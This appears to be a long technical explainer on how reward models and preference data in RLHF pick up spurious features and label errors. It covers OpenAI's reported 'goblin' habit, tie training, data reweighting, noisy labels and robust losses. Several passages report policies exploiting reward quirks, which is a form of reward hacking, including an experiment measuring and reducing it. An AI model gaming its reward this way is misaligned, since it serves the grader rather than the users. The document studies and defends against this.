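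The correlation is enough, however, to predict what the policy will learn. The formula that Shapira and colleagues derived for sycophancy works for any property of a response, regardless of why the goblin responses score higher. A rare word can spread quickly because optimization multiplies its odds by the average of exp(r/β) over responses with the word, divided by the average over responses without it. If β = 0.1 and the word always adds 0.3 points to the reward, that ratio is about 20, so a word that appeared in one response in 1,000 would appear in about one in 50.

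The repair depends on the cause, because a reward that favors whimsical metaphors will keep favoring them after a developer stops the model from overusing the word "goblin". OpenAI later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, which suggests that the reward favored a broader pattern.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the differences, so the 76.2% is hard to interpret. The smallest number of datasets that gives this percentage is 21, with 16 of them positive. If each dataset were equally likely to be positive or negative, 16 or more would be positive about 1.3% of the time. That would be fairly strong evidence against a coincidence if OpenAI had chosen this reward to test in advance, but weaker if it had picked the most suspicious of many rewards. Goblins were also concentrated in Nerdy conversations, which makes a coincidence less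 likely.

The grader may not have misjudged any single response. OpenAI says one "little goblin" could be charming, and it might be a fair sign of the style the reward was meant to encourage. The problem was repetition across conversations, which a grader can't detect when it is given one response at a time.

### How the habit left its prompt

OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt. To see whether the habit was spreading, it tracked goblin mentions during training with and without that prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

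A language model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If training raises the score of "goblin" by the same amount in every context, it multiplies the word's odds by the same factor everywhere. For example, the word's rate might double from 1% to 2% under the Nerdy prompt and from 0.02% to 0.04% elsewhere. The parallel rise would be expected if the model had learned to say "goblin" more often in general, with little of the change specific to requests to be nerdy.

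OpenAI measured the parallel rise in the two rates, but it inferred that the Nerdy training caused both increases, and it suitably hedged that claim with "the evidence suggests". Another reward or a change in the data could have raised both rates. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would have tested this, but the report doesn't mention one. OpenAI also acknowledges that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

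A controlled experiment makes the transfer more plausible. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned two small open models on responses that always contained the word "goblin". They trained a separate copy under each of 15 system prompts and tested it under the others. Copies trained under "You are a helpful assistant" also used the word widely under the other prompts, while copies trained under some other prompts mostly used it only under the prompt they were trained with.

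Zhao and colleagues think this depends on how close a prompt is to the model's default persona, its behavior without special instructions. They measured closeness by comparing the model's internal activations with and without the prompt before fine-tuning. Across goblins and three other behaviors, greater distance from the default went with less spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. They also tested this directly by training a model to respond under a playful prompt as it would with no prompt. Behaviors it learned afterwards spread further. The gap between the training prompt and the other prompts fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points for sycophancy, and from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins.

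By this account, a personality as distinctive as Nerdy should have contained the habit fairly well. The experiment therefore shows that such transfer can happen, but it doesn't explain why the habit spread so evenly in ChatGPT. The goblin models also learned from examples rather than rewards. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, the researchers added a KL penalty for changing the model's behavior under a reference persona. Reward hacking fell from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. A developer training an optional personality could try the same penalty.

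OpenAI says the habit can also spread through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. Earlier models wrote some of these examples during reinforcement learning. If the examples mention goblins, the next model learns to treat such mentions as part of normal good writing. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

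A model trained on a random sample of its own responses should learn roughly the rate of goblins it already had, but reusing responses can move the habit from one context to another. Suppose 4% of Nerdy responses and 0.04% of other responses contain a goblin. If Nerdy responses make up a tenth of the new fine-tuning data and are included without their system prompt, the average rate in the data is 0.44%, or 11 times the old rate outside Nerdy. Choosing examples by their reward would raise the rate further. OpenAI established that the words were in the data, but it doesn't report how many of the examples came from Nerdy training or how much they affected GPT-5.5.

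OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. Such a filter needs care because most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality but used the words more than GPT-5.4 had without it, so the habit clearly no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt.

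When employees noticed the goblins while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures, unless they are clearly relevant. The public learned of the instruction when OpenAI posted the prompt on GitHub. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that it appeared there twice. The instruction suppresses the words without changing the model's weights. The best test of OpenAI's explanation would be to train a model without the reward and on filtered data, but the report gives no figures for how often such a model mentions the creatures.

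### Looking for shortcuts that are not on a list

One employee happened to have seen a few goblins in ChatGPT's responses, so OpenAI caught the habit early. Its audit can only start once someone has named a word to check, and a reward could favor thousands of other words.

Software can do part of the search. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for features that predict which response is preferred, without starting from a preset list. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, it rediscovered the known biases toward length and formatting. Among safety questions, an apologetic refusal perfectly predicted the preferred response. Many of those refusals were presumably correct, though, so a feature that predicts the label isn't necessarily spurious. *RewardExplainer* (2026) added counterfactual tests and found six features that a policy might exploit. Fine-tuning on data built around these features improved three reward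 models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general ability.

Both methods produce a list of suspected spurious features. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy that doesn't need such a list.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with β·log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward. They assumed that this term is a weighted sum of features and that the differences between responses are small. These assumptions let them solve for the weights that training would reach with unlimited data.

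Take just two features, quality and goblins, and scale each so that its mean squared difference between the two responses in a pair is 1. Their solution then gives

w_goblins = (2/β) · (μ_goblins − ρ·μ_quality) / (1 − ρ²)

Here μ is how much more of a feature the preferred response has on average, and ρ is the average product of the differences in quality and goblins, which measures how closely the two vary together. The weight on quality has the same form with the two features swapped. Goblins can therefore get a weight because preferred responses contain more of them, or because they tend to appear alongside quality. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of that weight more precise.

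The weight is zero when μ_goblins equals ρ·μ_quality. Although Moya and colleagues treat this equality as a coincidence that will not normally occur in data, annotators who followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly and judged only quality would produce it, because logistic regression with enough data recovers the true weights. The theorem is therefore most worrying when the spurious feature influences the annotators, or when the model can detect it more easily than quality, and both seem common.

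The remedy is to add *ties*, which are pairs of equally good responses, to the training data and to choose the "preferred" one at random. Suppose the model scores the response with a goblin 2 points higher than its equal. The loss averages 1.13 over the two possible labels, compared with 0.69 if the model scored them equally, because a confident mistake raises the loss more than a confident correct prediction lowers it. Training therefore shrinks the difference in scores. Since the responses are equally good, it can do this only by reducing the weight on whatever else distinguishes them.

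The effect is easy to calculate for two features. Let μ_quality be 0.5, μ_goblins 0.4 and ρ 0.6, and measure the weights in units of 2/β:

| Training data | Weight on quality | Weight on goblins |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 30% ties | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| 30% ties, with twice the difference in goblins | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| No ties, μ_goblins reduced to 0 | 0.78 | −0.47 |

In the last row, a developer has balanced the data so that preferred and rejected responses contain the same number of goblins on average, but goblins are still correlated with quality. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) points out that canceling the average difference does not remove this second source of spurious weight. In this row, that correlation makes the model avoid goblins. Ties, by contrast, push the weight toward zero but not past it.

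The researchers tested this by training a small neural network on artificial preference data with a spurious feature, then reversing the correlation. Its accuracy was about 25%, and increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs didn't help. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% with 32,000 pairs.

They also trained a Llama model with one billion parameters to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Other details, such as the size of the lobby, were irrelevant but almost perfectly correlated with quality in training. After ordinary DPO, the model chose correctly 92% of the time when this correlation held, 74% when it was absent and 64% when it was reversed. Adding 30% ties, which were pairs of equally good hotels, with large differences in the irrelevant details changed these figures to 92%, 83% and 87%. The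 model still relied on those details to some extent, since a model that ignored them would have scored the same on all three tests. Ties with small differences raised accuracy under the reversed correlation only to 77%, which suggests that the improvement didn't come only from more data.

*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the work, suggests letting annotators mark two responses as about equally good. The researchers believe some companies already collect such ties and then discard them. Another option is to ask a model to change a response in many ways without changing its quality, and have annotators check the result. Some of the changes would involve features that nobody had thought of.

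Ties can be hard to recognize. If annotators think a flattering answer is better than an equally good plain one, they won't mark the pair as equal. In the comments on the post, the researchers agreed that ties can't correct errors that remain in even the most careful judgment available. Goblins look like an easier case, since an annotator who sees one harmless mention of a goblin may well call the two responses equal.

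Rare features raise a different problem, because few ties involve them. If the two responses differ in their mentions of goblins in only one tie in 1,000, a set of 10,000 ties contains just ten that bear on the habit. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, show that a tie has no effect if the model already scores the two responses equally. They therefore choose the ties with the largest differences in score, which requires only running the model on each pair. Under simplifying assumptions, this is the best choice available from the scores alone. In their experiments, it reduced spurious reliance about as much as random selection did with more ties. A large difference in score between supposedly equal responses might also reveal an unknown habit, though sometimes it will mean that the annotator was wrong to call them equal.

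### Reweighting the data that taught the bias

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) change how much each preference pair counts without changing the pairs themselves. They trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, on 74,508 pairs and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents correct and incorrect answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. The correct answer is more elaborate in Easy comparisons, the styles match in Normal ones, and the incorrect answer is more elaborate in Hard ones. The model scored 87.6% on Easy and 42.4% on Hard, which is worse than guessing.

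To find out which pairs were responsible, Wang and colleagues sampled many slightly altered copies of the model that still fitted the training data well. For each copy they recorded the loss on every training pair and on each part of the benchmark. If the copies that fit a certain pair unusually well also tend to do badly on Hard, giving that pair more weight should make the Hard results worse. The *susceptibility* of a benchmark loss to a training pair expresses this as a covariance:

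χ = −Cov(benchmark loss, loss on the pair − average training loss)

A positive value means more weight on the pair would raise the benchmark loss. The researchers specified the change they wanted, mainly a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on Hard, and calculated the smallest adjustment to the weights that should produce it. About 5% of the pairs got a negative weight. The researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs, then retrained the reward model.

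| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, 3 targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, 15 targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |

With three targets, one for each level of difficulty, accuracy rose on Hard about as much as it fell on Easy. The model relied less on style but didn't become better at judging answers of the same style. Accuracy on Hard rose from 29.9% to 65.9% for chat but hardly changed for code.

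A serious side effect was that Easy accuracy, on questions that sound dangerous but deserve an answer, fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced much of this to 2,112 training pairs in which annotators had rejected a short refusal in favor of an answer at least twice as long. Those pairs had taught the model not to refuse needlessly, but they also rewarded length, and the method had cut their average weight to 0.27. Restoring their weights to 1 reduced the fall from 44.1 to 13.3 percentage points without losing the gain on Hard. A repair can move a bias instead of removing it. Using 15 targets, with separate ones for each subject, nearly eliminated the side effect but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by more.

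Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, although the resulting weights could be reused. The weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 in a larger one, but by only 2.8 in a Llama model. The researchers took the targets from the same benchmark they used to measure success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test. They didn't train a policy against the repaired reward model.

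The method can correct a bias without anyone describing it, but it needs examples on which the bias leads to the wrong answer. RM-Bench has such examples because its designers already suspected length and formatting biases. Correcting the goblin habit would have required pairs in which the response with the goblin was the worse one, and nobody had a reason to collect those before noticing the word.

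## Wrong and disputed labels in human preference data

Wang, Donoway and Murfet made a reward model less biased by swapping the labels on about 5% of their preference pairs, but this doesn't mean the annotators were wrong about those pairs. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how many labels are wrong by running Cleanlab, a program that looks for labeling errors, on five public datasets.

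| Dataset | Source of the labels | Labels | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People, for Nvidia | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers, for Anthropic | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | Votes on Reddit comments | 355,456 | 47.77% |

If 47.77% of SHP's labels were random mistakes, a reward model could learn almost nothing from them, because labels chosen by coin flip would be wrong half the time. Whether the figure should be read this way depends on how the program works.

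### How Cleanlab flags a label

Cleanlab uses confident learning, a method that Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang published in 2021. For each item, it needs a predicted probability from a classifier that was not trained on that item's label. Suppose responses are labeled "good" or "bad", and those labeled "good" have an average predicted probability of 70% of being good. Cleanlab then uses 70% as the threshold for "good". A response labeled "bad" counts as a suspected error if its probability of being good is 75%, but not if it is 65%. Cleanlab estimates the noise rate from the number of suspected errors. In its usual setting, it then flags roughly that share of the labels, starting with those that the classifier's predictions contradict most strongly.

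A flag can therefore mean that the annotator made a mistake, that the annotator had a preference most people don't share, or that the classifier is weak. If every label in a dataset is right but the classifier's predictions are unrelated to them, about half the items with each label will pass the threshold for the other one, so the estimated noise rate will be about 50%. SHP's 47.77% is close to that, and may mostly reflect how hard it is to guess Reddit votes from a single comment.

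The form of the labels probably explains much of the difference between the datasets. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF contain ratings of single responses. HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses ranked higher, but Pan and colleagues' method works on one response at a time. HH-RLHF's 321,600 labels are twice the number of pairs in its training set, so one response in each pair seems to have been labeled "good" and the other "bad". If both answers about the wine stain were good, the slightly worse one would still be labeled "bad". A classifier that rated it good would contradict that label, even though the annotator's comparison was right.

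A low flag rate doesn't prove that labels are right, either. If an annotator always chose the longer response, their labels would be very predictable, so Cleanlab would flag few of them.

### Mistakes and disagreements

Studies that keep the pairs together give lower estimates for HH-RLHF. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders and averaged their reward gaps for each pair. The average contradicted the human label for about 25% of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs where the average most strongly supported the label, 54.4% of pairs with an average near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 where the average most strongly contradicted it.

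*RLTHF* (2025) tested whether reversing the human labels that a reward model contradicts improves training. A reward model trained on all the human labels contradicted 25% of them in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. Policies trained with DPO improved more when the researchers flipped those labels than when they kept the originals. This suggests that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled, though some of the original labels may have been right.

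Agreement between annotators is another source of evidence. Wang and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's labelers. Suppose each pair has a correct answer, and two annotators get it wrong independently with probability e. They agree with probability

(1 − e)² + e²

An agreement rate of 63% then implies an e of 24.5%, and 72.6% implies 16.4%. If Anthropic's researchers were always right, the crowd workers would have been wrong 37% of the time.

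The same formula applies if nobody makes mistakes and e is instead the share of people who prefer the less popular response. A 63% agreement rate would also arise if 24.5% of people sincerely held the minority view on each pair, so we can't tell from the rate alone whether annotators are careless or have different tastes.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined why people disagreed in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where three to five annotators had judged each pair of responses. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Three of the researchers read 50 of these disputed pairs from each dataset and assigned each pair one or more causes of disagreement.

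| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, the user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response had 356 words and the other 53, and neither choice seems like an error. Zhang and colleagues found that style or an unclear request influenced more than 75% of the disagreements, and concluded that most reflect individual preferences rather than annotator errors. They inferred these causes from the text without asking the annotators, and agreed only moderately on what the causes were. A careless annotator might also pick the longer response. Even so, it would be a mistake to read a flag rate of 39% as an error rate.

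Some datasets look clean because their makers removed the disputes. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out examples on which annotators strongly disagreed.

### What random flips do to a reward

Random errors are the easiest to analyze. Suppose a careful annotator would prefer response A to response B with probability p, but annotators flip a share e of all labels at random. The dataset will then record A as the preferred response with probability

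p_observed = (1 − e)·p + e·(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2e)·(p − ½)

If p is 0.9 and e is 0.2, the result is 0.74. Under the Bradley-Terry model the reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)), so it falls from 2.20 to 1.05. A still has the higher reward, because 1 − 2e is positive whenever fewer than half the labels are flipped.

The flips shrink large gaps more than small ones. With the same 20% flip rate, a preference of 60% keeps 59% of its reward gap, while a preference of 99% keeps only 29%. No gap can exceed log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Because the shrinkage is uneven, a developer can't undo it by multiplying every reward by a constant or by lowering the KL coefficient β.

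Random label flips can also reverse the order of two responses that nobody compared directly. Suppose A beats C 99% of the time, B beats D 90% of the time, and D beats C 90% of the time. A's true reward is 4.60 above C's, and B's is 4.39 above C's (the sum of two gaps of about 2.20), so A is better than B. After 20% of the labels are flipped at random, A's learned reward is only 1.35 above C's, while B's is 2.09 above C's (two gaps of about 1.05). A model that fitted these three comparisons exactly would rank B above A, however many labels it had. Actual reward models also learn from similar responses to other prompts, so such reversals may be uncommon.

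More labels help with errors that average out. If a fraction e of labels are flipped, telling which of two nearly equal responses is better takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as it would with no flips. That factor is about 2.8 at a flip rate of 20% and 25 at 40%. Aouad and colleagues, whose randomly drawn labels often differed from the true order, also suspect that more comparisons are needed before the noise averages out.

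### Errors that follow the prompt or the response

Annotators probably make more mistakes when comparing answers to a tax question than when comparing birthday messages. If the chance of a flipped label depends only on the prompt and stays below 50%, the better of two responses still wins most of the recorded comparisons. But the rewards for tax answers will be closer together, so a KL-regularized policy will learn less from them.

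Labeling errors that depend on the response can reverse which response is preferred. Suppose A is a thorough answer and B a short one, and careful annotators would prefer A 60% of the time. Of the annotators who would have preferred A, 30% don't read to the end and choose B. Nobody makes the opposite mistake. Annotators will then choose A only 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the time, so the reward gap changes from 0.41 in A's favor to 0.32 in B's.

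Only 18% of these labels are wrong, fewer than in the example of random flips. Random flips at that rate would have left A ahead, with 56% of the labels. If the habit extends to other prompts, brevity becomes a spurious feature, and collecting more labels from the same annotators won't correct it.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared the two kinds of error by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF after flipping some of the labels. They chose which labels to flip at random in one condition and by response length in the other, which made shorter responses look better. They measured how often the model gave the preferred response in a test pair the higher score.

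| Method and type of flip | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| DPO, by length | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr. DPO, random | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| Dr. DPO, by length | 66.2 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 44.9 |
| GAPO, random | 66.8 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 62.8 | 59.8 |
| GAPO, by length | 66.8 | 63.3 | 58.3 | 56.6 | 52.0 |

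With ordinary DPO, flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by 1.0 percentage point, while flipping 10% by length lowered it by 11.6 points. The DPO results don't fall steadily as the flip rate rises, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. The original HH-RLHF labels are also disputed, which helps explain why no method exceeded 67% accuracy.

Dr. DPO is a version of DPO designed to resist wrong labels. It resisted random errors, but when 20% or more of the labels were flipped based on length, it performed worse than ordinary DPO and worse than chance. This is probably because it gives less weight to pairs that the model fits badly. Random errors fit badly once the model has learned the general pattern. Length-based errors form their own pattern, and a model that learns it will fit the correct labels badly instead.

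Cho and colleagues' method, GAPO, slightly shifts the model's parameters in the direction that most reduces its average preference margin, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fall furthest. It was more robust, but it detects wrong labels poorly. In a test with 20% of the labels flipped at random, 30.1% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth of the data were wrong, so most of the pairs it discounted were correct. In the highest-weighted fifth, 16.9% were wrong.

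Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, studied preference labels that also record how strong the preference is. Labels in the HelpSteer2 dataset have seven levels, from −3 for "significantly worse" to +3 for "significantly better". Their reward model learns thresholds that divide the scale of reward differences into seven intervals, one per level. They replaced some of the training labels with random levels and tested the reward model on two benchmarks.

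| Labels redrawn at random | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

These percentages are the share of labels redrawn, not the share of preferences reversed. A redrawn label has a three-in-seven chance of reversing the preference, a three-in-seven chance of preserving it and a one-in-seven chance of being a tie. Redrawing half the labels therefore reverses only about 21% of the preferences, which is partly why the model seems robust.

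In another test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels one level up or down. Even when they moved every label, the RewardBench average was 84.6%, slightly higher than with the original labels. They call this "systematic shift noise", but they chose the direction of each move at random, with equal probability, so the error did not follow any property of the responses. A one-level move can also turn a slight preference into a tie but never into the opposite preference. The experiment shows that the model tolerates imprecise ratings of strength, but it gives little evidence about the effect of annotators who consistently favor the wrong response.

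### How far the errors reach the policy

In 2024, Wang and colleagues studied how label errors in HH-RLHF affect reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the usual algorithm. They flipped the labels that their ten reward models contradicted, softened the ambiguous ones, and required larger reward gaps where the models strongly agreed. They report that PPO with the resulting reward models ran more stably and produced a better final policy. The noisy pairs had apparently been harmful, but the new reward models combined several changes, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the wrong labels.

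Softening, or *label smoothing*, trains the reward model as if each label had a small chance α of being wrong:

loss = −(1 − α)·log σ(gap) − α·log σ(−gap)

The loss is lowest when the model gives the preferred response a probability of 1 − α, so the reward gap can't grow without limit. In one pair that benefits from this treatment, the user asked for help with a running routine. The two responses were slightly different questions about what the user wanted, and the ten models' average reward gap between them was 0.003.

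Later experiments deliberately flipped labels and measured the resulting policy, with varied results. Cho and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference policy. Flipping 20% of the labels at random lowered its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge, from 32.1% to 25.1%. GAPO's win rate fell by about as much, from 35.7% to 27.8%.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues found a smaller effect in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025). They trained a Llama model with three billion parameters on 20,000 pairs, and GPT-4o-mini compared its answers with reference answers. With ordinary DPO, flipping 40% of the labels lowered the model's win rate from 84.5% to 79.6% on HH-RLHF and from 60.3% to 55.5% on UltraFeedback. The researchers had fine-tuned the model to imitate preferred responses before DPO,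 so much of its quality may have come from that stage.

### Losses that tolerate random flips

If a developer knows the flip rate, a corrected loss can cancel the errors on average. Let ℓ(z) be the ordinary loss when the response labeled as preferred leads by a reward gap of z. The corrected loss is

ℓ_corrected(z) = [(1 − e)·ℓ(z) − e·ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2e)

A pair has the right label with probability 1 − e and the wrong one with probability e. Averaging ℓ_corrected(z) and ℓ_corrected(−z) with these weights cancels the ℓ(−z) terms. The remaining term, [(1 − e)² − e²]·ℓ(z)/(1 − 2e), equals ℓ(z), the loss under the right label.

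The correction assumes that every pair has the same flip rate and that the developer knows it. Dividing by 1 − 2e also magnifies chance variation, by a factor of 1.7 at a flip rate of 20% and 5 at 40%. Overestimating the rate can be worse, because it can leave training with no finite solution. In the example where 20% flips turned a preference of 90% into 74%, a developer who assumed 30% would infer a true preference of (0.74 − 0.3)/0.4, or 110%. The corrected loss would then keep falling as the reward gap grew.

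Nishimori and colleagues tested a version of DPO with this correction, which removes the bias in the loss, and gave it the true flip rate. With 40% of labels flipped, its win rate was 79.7% on HH-RLHF and 55.2% on UltraFeedback, almost the same as ordinary DPO's.

They propose *symmetric losses*, for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) always equals a constant K. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), where e^z is the exponential function rather than the flip rate. With flip rate e, the expected loss is

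(1 − e)·ℓ(z) + e·(K − ℓ(z)) = (1 − 2e)·ℓ(z) + e·K

Random label flips rescale the sigmoid loss and add a constant, but they don't move its minimum, so the developer doesn't need to know the flip rate. The sigmoid loss also never exceeds 1, so a few wrong labels can't dominate training as they can with the logistic loss.

A symmetric loss recovers the order of the responses but not the size of the reward gaps. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the right order is enough for the KL-regularized optimum to beat the reference policy, but they don't prove by how much. In an artificial task of choosing the larger of two handwritten digits, randomly flipping 40% of the labels lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 58.3% with the logistic loss and from 91.2% to 68.8% with the sigmoid loss. At the same flip rate, language models trained with the sigmoid loss had win rates of 82.1% on HH-RLHF and 60.7% on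 UltraFeedback, 2.5 and 5.2 points higher than with DPO.

The guarantee assumes that errors don't depend on the particular responses, which Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge is often untrue. They also argue that it covers one-sided errors, such as those of an annotator who always favors GPT-4's answers. The argument works for an annotator who favors whichever answer appears first, as long as the order is random. But a preference for one model's answers depends on the response, and the example of the thorough answer shows that such errors can cause the worse response to be preferred more often in the data. A model trained with a symmetric loss would then learn the wrong order too.

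### Leaving out the labels that don't fit

Pan and colleagues' own method, SelectiveRM, tries to identify the wrong labels by looking at similar responses. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of matching one distribution to another at the lowest total cost. Here the method matches labeled responses to the reward model's predictions. The cost of matching labeled response i to the prediction for response j is

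C_ij = ‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(r_i, r̂_j)

where z is a numerical representation of a response's meaning, r_i is the label and r̂_j is the predicted reward. A match is cheap when the responses are similar and the label fits the prediction. If nine nearly identical refusals have the label "safe" and a tenth has the label "unsafe", the tenth has no cheap match.

Ordinary optimal transport has to match every label. Partial optimal transport matches only a fraction κ of the data, so the method can drop the labels with the highest transport cost and train the reward model on the rest. Pan and colleagues set κ to 1 minus Cleanlab's estimate of the noise rate. For SHP, this rule would discard almost half the data, and much of that data would be good if most of the flags came from a weak detector.

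They tested the method on the three datasets with few flags, after flipping 20% of the training labels. On HelpSteer, the mean squared error of the predicted rewards was 0.063, compared with 0.083 for ordinary training and 0.066 for the strongest competing method. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it was 0.057, compared with 0.089 for ordinary training and 0.062 for the strongest competing method. After 20 steps of GRPO against the improved reward model, a Qwen policy gave safe responses to 74.5% of the harmful prompts in one benchmark, compared with 72.7% with an ordinary reward model. On two other benchmarks, the improved reward model led to safe responses 26.8% and 68.4% of the time, compared with 21.7% and 65.8% with the ordinary one.

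Pan and colleagues criticize earlier methods for assuming uniform noise, but they themselves flipped labels at fixed rates regardless of the response's content. SelectiveRM assumes that similar responses deserve similar rewards and that correct labels fit their neighbors better than wrong ones do. They acknowledge that the method could fail when errors resemble a real pattern. If most annotators rewarded flattery, the labels from the few who marked it down would fit poorly, and the method would tend to discard the better judgments.

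### When the noise is someone's preference

Suppose 70% of users prefer a short answer to a certain question and 30% prefer a detailed one, and every label is sincere. A Bradley-Terry model trained on all the labels learns a reward gap of 0.85 in favor of the short answer. If a filter removes the 30% as noise, or a developer records only the majority's choice, the data will look unanimous and the gap will grow as large as training allows.

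Zhang and colleagues found a similar loss of information in practice. On HelpSteer2, a reward model trained on combined ratings scored two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators preferred the same response, and 1.34 points apart when they strongly preferred opposite ones. Skywork, a large public reward model, gave the response it scored higher an average winning probability of 76% even on pairs that most annotators had called ties.

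Even when every label is kept, the minority may almost never get the answer they want. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the reward gap of 0.85 gives the short answer odds of almost 5,000 to one, so the policy would nearly always give the answer that 70% of users prefer. This may be a minor annoyance when people disagree about length, since users can ask for more detail, but it matters more when they disagree about what a model should refuse. In MultiPref, safety was a factor in 16% of the disputed pairs that the researchers examined, including a pair about physically disciplining a pet.

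The minority may also be factually right. Some of the disputes Zhang and colleagues examined involved mistakes in a response, which they note can be hard to detect. If only one of four annotators notices that a proof is wrong, majority voting removes the most useful label.

Zhang and colleagues suggest modeling each reward as a distribution, so that two responses can have similar averages but different amounts of disagreement. Their models distinguished disputed pairs from agreed ones better than ordinary reward models did, with an AUROC 0.16 higher (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A developer could use this to treat disputed pairs as ties, or to train the policy to ask what the user wants. The evaluation would have to change too, because LLM judges tend to pick a winner even when people are divided, which can penalize a model for asking.

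Filtering out annotators who click at random is still reasonable, and a developer can look for them without assuming that the majority is right, for example by showing people some of the same pairs again a few weeks later. Annotators usually repeat a sincere preference but often don't repeat a careless choice. This wouldn't expose a mistake that someone makes consistently, such as overlooking the same error in a proof, so an expert needs to judge those pairs. HH-RLHF has only one label for each pair, which is too little to tell a slip from a minority view.

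## Random and systematic grading errors in reinforcement learning

A preference dataset is complete before the reward model trains on it, so its wrong labels don't change during training. But a verifier grades new answers throughout reinforcement learning, and the policy can change which answers it produces. If the verifier accepts every answer that contains a certain word, the policy can learn to use that word, and an error that was rare at first can become very common. In 2026, several groups studied this by planting known errors in otherwise accurate verifiers and comparing the rewards a policy received with the correct rewards.

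### How random errors shrink the reward gap

Let a be the verifier's false positive rate and b its false negative rate, and suppose the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. A right answer then earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − b, and a wrong answer earns it with probability a. The expected difference between them is

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

Statisticians call this number Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. If a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, right answers receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, so J = 0.7. When both error rates equal e, J is 1 − 2e, the same factor that appeared with randomly flipped preference labels.

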